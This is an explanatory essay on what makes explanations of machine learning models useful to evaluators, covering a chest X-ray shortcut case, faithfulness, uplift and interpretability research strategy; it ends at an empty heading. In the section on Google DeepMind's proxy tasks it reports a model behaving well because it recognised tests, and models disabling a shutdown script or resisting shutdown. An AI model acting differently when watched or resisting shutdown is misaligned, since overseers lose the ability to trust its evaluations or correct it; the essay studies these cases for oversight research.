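# What makes an explanation of a machine learning model useful to its evaluator

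## Explanations and the people who use them to judge a model

A machine learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing it rule by rule. The fitting produces a set of numbers, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model gave one answer and not another. Many people must still judge such models. A regulator decides whether a diagnostic system may go on sale, a doctor decides whether to act on its result, and a safety researcher decides whether a language model (a system that produces text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) will behave as its makers intend. AI agents now do some of this work too. An *evaluator* is any person or AI agent who must judge a model or one of its outputs.

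An *explanation* is any information an evaluator receives about a model's workings or reasons, beyond the output itself. Researchers have invented many kinds under the headings of "interpretability" and "explainable AI". Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) point out in *Interpretability and Explainability* that these two terms still have no agreed definition. For a long time, few people tested whether any of these explanations made an evaluator better at judging. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the field's evaluations largely rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

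### A chest X-ray classifier with a shortcut

A well-documented failure in medical imaging makes a good running example. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray to mark left from right, and the tokens differ from hospital to hospital. So do the patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai in New York 34.2 percent of the images carried a pneumonia label; at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) only 1.2 percent did. With a gap that wide, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image already reaches an AUC of 0.861. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient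 ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.)

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To find out why, they built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, the network did about as well on images from Indiana (0.732) as on images from the two hospitals (0.739). When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the score for the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score for Indiana fell to 0.641, because the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue to the disease.

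The token is one part of the image that reveals the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and heat maps of that network highlighted the token. This does not prove that the pneumonia network relied on the token, since most regions of the image revealed the hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) provide more direct evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, and the classifier's predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

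Suppose a hospital is considering a pneumonia classifier whose output depends mostly on a marker in the corner of the image and only a little on the lung.

### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The scores appear as highlighted words in text or as a heat map, also called a saliency map, on an image. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main ways to compute them. Some methods mask one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others compute the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in each part. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages a feature's contribution across many combinations of the other features. For the X-ray classifier, a heat map that works will highlight the marker.

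A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complicated one. LIME, a widely used method, builds a surrogate for a single input. For an image, it repeatedly hides random patches, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show which patches mattered, so LIME's result is also a feature attribution. Other surrogates approximate the model across all its inputs. For the X-ray classifier, a one-line rule that flags every image with a Mount Sinai marker might reproduce most of the outputs.

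Counterfactual explanations show what change to the input would have changed the output. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that this form may especially suit physicians because it helps them reconstruct a line of reasoning that they can agree or disagree with. DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. The generators clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a single disease to an existing X-ray; the edit shifted the predictions for unrelated diseases in every classifier tested. A nearest-example explanation shows the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the current one. If those cases share a marker but have quite different lungs, the model is probably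 relying on the marker.

Language models can also explain their own answers, either through step-by-step reasoning before the answer (a "chain of thought") or through a justification after it. A language model that accepts images might flag our X-ray and write that it shows a hazy opacity in the left lower lobe. The sentence reads like a radiologist's report whether or not the opacity contributed to the flag. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favors explanations that sound right over accurate ones.

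The newest tools work on a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each list into a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary, with only a few features active at once. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An SAE for the X-ray classifier might contain a feature that is active whenever a metal token is in the image.

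An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, without using the dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. In each, they inserted activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and then asked a question, such as whether the original text was positive in tone. The training was possible because such questions have known answers, but it remains unclear how far to trust the oracle on questions whose answers nobody knows.

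Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One writes a short description of an activation *h*, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², assuming that a description good enough to reconstruct the activation should contain much of what it encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Their descriptions usually got the theme of a passage right but sometimes included invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty.

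### Accepting an output and approving a model

Evaluators use explanations to judge either a single output or the model as a whole, and these two jobs are easy to confuse. A radiologist looking at one flagged film has to decide whether to accept that output. The hospital's purchasing committee has to decide whether the classifier is fit for use at all, and on which patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related distinction between "local" explanations, which give the reasons for a specific decision, and "global" ones, which show general patterns and suit a search for bias. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a committee that looks through several hundred heat maps is learning about the model even though each heat map is a local explanation.

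For the committee, a series of heat maps that highlight the marker is close to decisive, because a classifier that depends on one hospital's tokens cannot be trusted where the tokens differ. One such map is much less useful to the radiologist. It shows that the flag is poor evidence about this patient's lungs, but the patient may have pneumonia anyway, and at a hospital where a third of the images carry that label, the flag will often be right. The radiologist can only read the film as if the flag did not exist. A map that highlights a faint shadow the radiologist had missed does help with that patient, because the radiologist can check the shadow by eye, but it gives the committee almost no evidence about performance in Indiana.

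Most heat maps fall into neither category. They land somewhere on the chest and look reasonable, and the hope is that a reader will catch the wrong outputs because their maps look odd. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used two classifiers trained on NIH images, with 303,768 decisions from each, at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For every map, they calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest region, allowing for the region's size. Between 47 and 66 percent of the classifiers' flags were wrong, depending on classifier and site, and the wrong flags usually had maps as anatomically sensible as the right ones. They reason that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which sits in the chest just as real disease does.

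Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to radiologists, who might notice something that a single measure of concentration misses. Still, their result and DeGrave's together suggest that heat maps are better suited to deciding whether to approve a model than whether to accept one of its outputs. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health, likewise recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems and to catch their flaws.

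### Faithfulness, plausibility and uplift

Nearly every discussion of whether an explanation is good involves two properties. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, and *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to separate the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. When readers rate an explanation highly, they are rating its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

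Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is a third property, and an explanation can have it without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would give a false account of what the classifier did.

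Measuring an explanation's usefulness requires a *baseline*, which is how well the evaluator does without it, using only the input, the output (with any confidence score) and ordinary testing. *Uplift* is the evaluator's performance with the explanation minus that baseline, and it can be negative. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a tougher test, which compares the explanation with those that people write for one another.

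How useful the heat maps look on the Hanoi X-rays depends heavily on the baseline. Of the flags that one of Chapagai's classifiers raised there, 56.6 percent were false. Keeping only the half whose heat maps concentrated most on the chest would lower the false share to 50.3 percent, but keeping the half with the highest confidence scores, which the classifier already produces, would lower it to 42.1 percent. The maps also added little to the confidence-based signals. Across all the sites, they never raised the AUC of a detector calibrated at the training hospital by more than 0.011. They made the detector worse for this classifier in Hanoi, because the correlation between well-placed maps and correct flags there was the opposite of the one at the training hospital.

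A baseline can also show that a result is better than it looks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one test, an AI auditor with an NLA found a model's planted hidden motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time, but with other interpretability tools alone it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

The purchasing committee's baseline is mostly testing, which can reveal a lot without explanations. Zech and colleagues exposed their network's shortcut by trying it in Indiana and by varying the training data. By looking through the images, they also noticed that the emergency department's scanners stored them with the colors inverted. DeGrave's classifiers lost half their predictive performance on another hospital system's images, which would be enough to warn the committee without a heat map. The maps pointed to a specific possible shortcut, which the marker swap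 could then confirm. DeGrave and colleagues also argue, correctly it seems, that a test at an outside hospital will miss any shortcut that works there as well, such as a habitual difference in how patients are positioned. That is a good reason to expect uplift from explanations, but the study did not measure uplift, because it did not compare auditors who had the maps with auditors who had only the films and the test scores.

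Grading explanations without running such comparisons is difficult because an explanation can be faithful but useless. A printout of all 6,963,081 parameters of Zech's pneumonia network would be perfectly faithful, but no committee could use it. The heat map for one of Chapagai's two classifiers derives from an exact spatial breakdown of the score behind the output, yet it failed to pick out the wrong flags. Activation oracles have a similar problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

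An explanation can also be convincing and false, like the fluent sentence about the left lower lobe from a model whose output depended on the marker. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive but inaccurate explanation for it. They suggest that this may be worse than any other combination.

Formal scores are also an incomplete measure of how useful an explanation is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs rebuilt activations more accurately as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that had silently fabricated something. They found that performance on every task rose early in training, but that further training could reduce it on some tasks.

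## The argument over whether interpretability needs a stated purpose

Researchers have disagreed for a decade about whether to start by asking what an explanation is for. Starting from the audit seems sensible if further training can make an explanation tool score better while helping auditors less. Some researchers hold that an explanation can't be judged good or bad until someone has named its use. Others want to understand how models work first, because the best uses of that understanding may be ones nobody can name yet.

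### Explanation as a response to incompleteness

Engineers train a model on an objective they can write down, such as accuracy on labelled examples. The people who rely on the model also want it to be safe, to treat people fairly and to keep working when conditions change. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanations comes from *incompleteness*, their term for the fact that nobody can write such wishes down in full. No one can list every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass, or every confounding factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. If an explanation shows how a model reaches its outputs, a person can check that reasoning against things they know but couldn't write into the objective.

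Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can calculate and plan around. They can do this for an estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors, or for the variance that comes from a small dataset. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size, because whatever would reveal the error is missing from the problem as stated. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had both problems. More images from its home hospitals would have narrowed the margin of error on its score there, but would not have shown that it would do worse in Indiana.

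Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which they expect the problem to be incomplete:

- A scientist wants knowledge from the model, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is. The best the scientist can do is ask for explanations and convert them into knowledge.
- A system must be safe, but the task is too complex for anyone to list all the ways it could fail.
- A system must be ethical, and the relevant idea of fairness is too abstract to encode. Even where engineers encode protection for particular groups, they may miss a bias that they never thought of.
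- The model's objective is a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Two objectives compete, such as privacy and the quality of predictions. Each may be perfectly well defined, but the exact trade-off between them may be unknown, so that someone has to decide case by case.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also name two cases in which nobody needs an explanation. In the first, a bad result has no significant consequences. In the second, people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Mistakes in collision avoidance can kill people, so it can qualify only under the second case. They therefore concede that enough testing can replace an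 explanation. They add that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had given those criteria formal definitions.

The argument from incompleteness convincingly shows that an evaluator needs something beyond the test score, but it doesn't show that a heat map, or any other particular explanation, will supply it. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves describe explanations as only one way of making incompleteness visible.

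### Several purposes under one word

A year earlier, Lipton (2016) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's formal objective, usually predictive performance on a test set, and the real consequences of using the model. The common metrics are calculated from only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those metrics don't measure.

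An example Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues shows how serious the omission can be. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate for the hospital's data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Held-out records from the same hospital would have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who saw it written down could have objected at once.

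Lipton found that researchers used "interpretability" to cover several goals, including trust, knowledge of causes, good performance in new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Trust alone has several meanings. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is enough, and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation can produce that feeling without helping anyone. Lipton also suggested a more practical meaning, which is that people lose nothing by handing control to a model that makes mistakes only on cases where they would too. To check this, an evaluator would need a breakdown of the model's errors alongside human errors, which heat maps don't provide.

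A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model partly because it was interpretable, but applicants can still raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, which does not make them more likely to repay a loan.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes that machine learning has a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, so they are of little use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. In Krishnan's view, the real goals are things like safety and non-discrimination, which people can often achieve by other means. The pneumonia network partly supports this. Zech and colleagues could nearly close the gap with Indiana by balancing the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, without knowing which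 pixels mattered.

But they had to suspect the hospital first, because balancing the data requires knowing what to balance. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest when an evaluator can state the goal precisely enough to test for it, which is impossible in most of Doshi-Velez and Kim's five situations. An explanation might still be useful in those situations by suggesting what to test.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote reduces the worry about opaque models in medicine to two purposes, ensuring that a model generalizes and getting the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. These are close to the concerns of the purchasing committee and the radiologist. Grote also treats explainable AI as one strategy among several. The alternatives include building models that are interpretable from the start and reliabilism, roughly the view that a well-tested process can deserve trust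 even if nobody knows how it works.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, bases the demand for a purpose on a rule from means-end epistemology, a branch of philosophy. The rule is that, given an end, a person ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. For Buchholz, the task of explainable AI is to provide instruments that produce explanations of a topic *t* for a stakeholder *s* to achieve a goal *g*. Nobody can judge whether an instrument is suitable until someone has specified the end in enough detail. Buchholz complains that European rules on data protection and AI demand transparency without specifying its end in enough detail.

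Naming the audience isn't enough, because the same person can want different things. A rejected loan applicant who asks why may be satisfied to learn that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan, but that answer doesn't help if the same applicant is curious about machine learning and wants to know how the system works.

Buchholz's rule is too permissive because it allows any method that furthers the end, even one that helps only slightly when an ordinary test would help more. An evaluator choosing between methods must also consider the actions open to them and the harm each error would do. These, together with the specific question the evaluator must answer, make up the *evaluative need*. The committee needs to know whether the classifier will find pneumonia in its own patients. It can buy the system, refuse it or restrict its use, and a missed case would probably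 do more harm than a false alarm.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

The argument revived in late 2025 among researchers who study language models. Google DeepMind's team for *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal computations, had been aiming at something close to complete reverse-engineering, meaning a full account of how a network turns inputs into outputs. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely given up that goal.

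The new approach starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). An example is finding hidden goals in future models. Since those models don't exist yet, researchers pick a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward the North Star. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe that they had moved closer to the North Star.

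The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations with few active features. That was already a *proxy evaluation*, a test on a substitute for the evaluator's real task, but the team came to think it was a poor one. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error would help, or how small the error had to be.

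The Google DeepMind team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would handle unfamiliar data better than one built on raw activations, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about the person or thing under discussion. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for open-ended discovery, and that a researcher who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for it.

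The team's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's usual tests fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers then computed a steering vector, a direction in the network's activations, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the direction for "this is a test" as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method.

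The example supports the team's case for simple methods, but it fits awkwardly in a debate about explanations because it gave the auditors a better test and little explanation. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the researchers used the model's internals to control it with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening.

A second case does involve an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model complied every time. The team ended its investigation there, without examining the network's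 internals.

Here the chain of thought supplied a hypothesis and the new prompt tested it, so the result didn't depend on the chain of thought being faithful. The diagnosis may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Such cases led the team to a rule it calls method minimalism. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering, or training a simple classifier (a "probe") on the activations, and develop something more complicated only when these fail. The rule in effect requires a baseline, and it is probably the least controversial part of the program.

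### Rival accounts that pass the same test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that reconstruction error proves little, and they give a mathematical reason. An encoder *r* turns an activation *x* into features, a decoder *q* turns the features back into an activation, and training reduces the error ‖*x* − *q*(*r*(*x*))‖². If *a* is any reversible way of mixing the features, applying its inverse after the encoder and *a* itself before the decoder changes the features but not the error, because the two operations cancel. One solution might have separate features for speech and music while another, equally accurate, blends them. Preferring solutions with few active features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

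They object that the pragmatic program's proxy tasks have a similar weakness. Several accounts of what happens inside a model may predict success on the proxy, and some of these may also predict failure on the real goal. Success on the proxy justifies a wider claim only when it rules out the accounts that predict failure. They call this requirement *identifiability*, meaning that the evidence must leave only accounts that agree on whatever the evaluator wants to know.

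In the steering experiment, subtracting the vector made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse. The model may behave worse whenever it doesn't suspect a test, or the vector may also have contained some concept related to misbehavior, so that subtracting it caused the conduct the auditors observed. Google DeepMind raises the second explanation but thinks it unlikely. The 8 percent figure is compatible with both explanations, which have very different implications for releasing the model.

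Joshi and colleagues use a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to help researchers match claims to evidence. Take a model that refuses harmful requests. If its activations predict when it will refuse, a researcher has found an association. If changing the activations changes how often it refuses, the researcher has shown the effect of an intervention under the conditions tested. A claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request it in fact obeyed is counterfactual and needs still stronger evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their methods supported. Some of this may be loose wording, since Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", as they acknowledge.

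Both sides cite the disappointing SAE classifiers. Google DeepMind takes them to show that practical tasks expose weak methods. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data, and that a better theory would have predicted the failure. Both readings seem right, since the task did reveal the problem, but only because the team tested on unfamiliar data.

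The objection is stronger when a claim is meant to apply more broadly. If a hospital finds that its radiologists make fewer mistakes with a certain explanation, it can use that explanation on similar patients without knowing why it works. Google DeepMind's claims nearly always have to apply more broadly than that, because its North Stars concern models that nobody has built. Joshi and colleagues offer no complete remedy, since they describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice. An easier but partial remedy is to choose tasks for which the rival accounts predict different results, such as testing the pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana.

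### Drifting proxies and unplanned discoveries

A proxy can also become unreliable once researchers optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions yet miss every strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own proxies, test on different data and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal.

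This is good advice, but it is hard to follow where it matters most. A hospital that relies on a proxy can eventually check it by counting the pneumonias it missed, but a safety researcher has no such count for the deceptions of a future model, so the proxy could diverge far from the real outcome before anyone noticed. This danger is greater for a task that researchers have used to tune a method than for one they kept aside until the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

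Other critics object to requiring a purpose at all. In a reply beneath Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity, and asking for a route to impact steers people away from such work. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. A plan limited to work that has an impact within ten years might have excluded both.

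Newton and Darwin are examples picked from the successes, so they don't show how many curious people found nothing useful. The team's own post contains better evidence for the objection. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5, the post's leading example of the pragmatic approach, began without a proxy task, when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind even says that optimizing for the eventual result would have been a mistake, because the auditors needed an accurate measurement of misbehavior, not the highest one they could produce. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character, and only then arrived at objective tasks, such as using the direction to make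 the model harder to manipulate.

The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, reports disagreement among its members, and wants some of the field to continue such research. But it argues that curiosity already attracts more researchers than the results justify. It suggests limiting exploratory work to about two weeks, after which the researcher should look for a task that could confirm the finding. It also thinks that Anthropic's group can follow looser rules because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models. Neither side has data on whether the field has too many curious researchers or too few, and the team admits that it finds this hard to judge.

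### Claims that could turn out to be false

Evaluators can test an explanation even when nobody has decided what it is for. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They connect each requirement to how much the evaluator knows beforehand.

When an evaluator has a clear criterion and has seen the model fail it, an explanation of the failure must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test or intervention could prove it wrong. Otherwise, a repair based on the explanation is guesswork. Lee and colleagues think that many current explanations don't meet this standard. Often, changing a supposed feature affects several behaviors at once or works on one input but not on a similar one, or the feature turns out to be only one of several with the same effect.

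In other cases the criterion is vague and the output looks fine. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine doctor. Spanish requires a gender, so the translation is acceptable, but the model may have assumed that doctors are men. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model produces such a translation. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only the first reading implies bias. Lee and colleagues ask that an interpretation be *reproducible*, meaning it holds on repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. They concede that both readings might pass. The two readings differ in what they predict for new sentences, such as one about a male nurse.

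The hardest case is a criterion nobody has thought of. If no one had ever considered gender bias in translation, a researcher might still notice that a network's representations of profession and gender are entangled, predict trouble with sentences that separate the two, and write a test set to find out. An explanation that supports such forecasts is *predictive*. This answers the worry behind incompleteness more directly than anything in the earlier literature, because it describes how an explanation could lead an evaluator to a missing criterion. The example is hypothetical, however, and Lee and colleagues do not report an experiment in which an explanation uncovered an unknown kind of failure.

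They rate four families of methods against the standard. Concept bottleneck models predict expert-chosen concepts, then base the output on those concepts. Attention methods show which parts of a text a language model weights most heavily.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
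| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgments about a literature, and a different reviewer might change several of them. A study by Kissane and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, supports the "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs. In that study, a feature that corresponded to refusal in chat conversations failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text.

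The pragmatists and their critics are closer on this point than they seem. Google DeepMind says that when a project aims at understanding, the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction, though the prediction should not be only about the researcher's own concepts. For example, "steering with this vector will increase blackmail" is a claim about behavior that anyone can check, while "this feature represents awareness of being tested" is weak evidence.

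Even so, an explanation could meet all three of Lee's requirements and be useless. For example, it might correctly predict, every time, that rotating a chest X-ray by one degree will change the classifier's score by a thousandth. That would be good evidence that the explanation is faithful, but the hospital would make the same decision without the explanation.

### Usefulness and research strategy

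Much of this argument is about how researchers should spend their time. Researchers who think curiosity leads to the best tools and those who prefer proxy tasks could run the same experiment on auditors and agree about the result. A researcher can discover an explanation without having a purpose in mind, but anyone who claims that the explanation helps needs to state one, because the claim has no meaning without a judgment to improve.

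Krishnan and Joshi raise questions about usefulness itself. Krishnan asks whether an evaluator could do as well without the explanation. A comparison with a good baseline can answer this. Joshi asks whether a measured benefit will hold when the model or setting changes. Answering that requires tests in more than one setting and some reason to think the next setting will be similar.

Supporters of complete reverse-engineering argue that a partial understanding of a model can find some dangers but can't rule out the rest, so only a full account could show that the model has no hidden plan to deceive. They would start with loose measures of whether an explanation matches the network and tighten them as methods improve. Barez and colleagues, who summarize this argument from a 2025 essay by Gao, rate the approach high on robustness to deception but low on scalability, and note that its results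 so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

The argument for complete explanations concerns one need of evaluators, which is assurance that something is absent from a model. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since finding one defect never proves that there are no others. But nobody has a complete explanation of a leading language model, so nobody has been able to measure whether one would help an evaluator.

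## How evaluations of explanations are classified

Watching evaluators do their real work with and without an explanation is slow and expensive, so researchers often use easier tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels, based on whether people take part and how closely the task resembles the real one. Many later writers build on this classification.

### Three levels of realism

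In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real people do a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the researcher counts their errors. If a system gives homework hints, the researcher checks whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow specialists to do a shorter or partial version of the task, because more of them will agree to take part.

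For the X-ray classifier, radiologists could read some films with only the classifier's flag and others with the flag and a heat map, and the researcher would compare the missed pneumonias and false alarms. To test heat maps for purchasing committees, the researcher would give several committees files on classifiers, some of which depend on the marker, and check whether the committees with heat maps rejected more of the bad classifiers without rejecting more of the good ones. Experiments like these measure uplift on the job itself. They are also the most expensive kind, especially with committees, which might take weeks over one decision.

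A *human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, while trying to preserve its essence. The participants can be lay people, who cost less and are easier to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They give three examples:

- In a *binary forced choice*, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
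- In *forward simulation*, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, an explanation and the output, and work out what change to the input would produce a different output. For an X-ray that the classifier flagged because of its marker, "cover the marker" would be a right answer.

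A forced choice records a preference, so it measures plausibility. Most participants would probably prefer a heat map that highlights the lungs to one that highlights the metal token, even if the classifier had ignored the lungs. The simulation tasks are more informative because their right answers depend on the model. But a participant with no medical knowledge could learn to predict the flag from the metal token, and this success would not show whether radiologists miss fewer pneumonias with the map.

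In a *functionally grounded* evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for an explanation's quality and calculates it without human participants. For example, a program could blank out the region that a heat map highlights and measure how far the pneumonia score falls, or it could count the highlighted pixels. Such tests can compare thousands of variants of an explanation, far more than a study with people could. A good score shows that the explanation has the property, but not that the property matters to a radiologist or a committee.

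### Two conditions that researchers often drop

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functional measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property being measured. A researcher who reports that a new method gives sparser explanations assumes that someone has already shown that people do better with sparse ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow exceptions when a method is too immature to test on people or when the experiment would be unethical, but even then the score isn't evidence that the explanations are useful.

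Researchers have mostly ignored this condition. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) criticize the field for proposing dozens of properties without checking that they help real users. They cite a survey that found over 100 mathematical formulations of such properties, including more than 23 for robustness.

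The other condition is that the baseline should include explanations written by people, such as a colleague's two-line note about why an X-ray looks suspicious. A heat map that prevents a few missed cases looks good compared with no explanation, but less so if the note prevents twice as many. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful experiment with fraud analysts, but even this experiment had no human-written explanations among its seven conditions.

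Some researchers have argued that automatic measures are better than studies with people, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collect their reasons in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. One is that participants favor simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalizes methods that reflect the network more accurately. This is a good objection to studies that ask participants to choose the better of two explanations. It applies much less to an experiment that counts how many pneumonias participants miss, because their preferences aren't part of the score.

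A compromise is to use the levels in sequence. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) recommends cheap, noisy tests to narrow the field before a study with real users, and includes baselines that are not explanations. This saves money only if the results of the cheap tests roughly predict those of the user study. Otherwise, the tests may discard the most useful explanation.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

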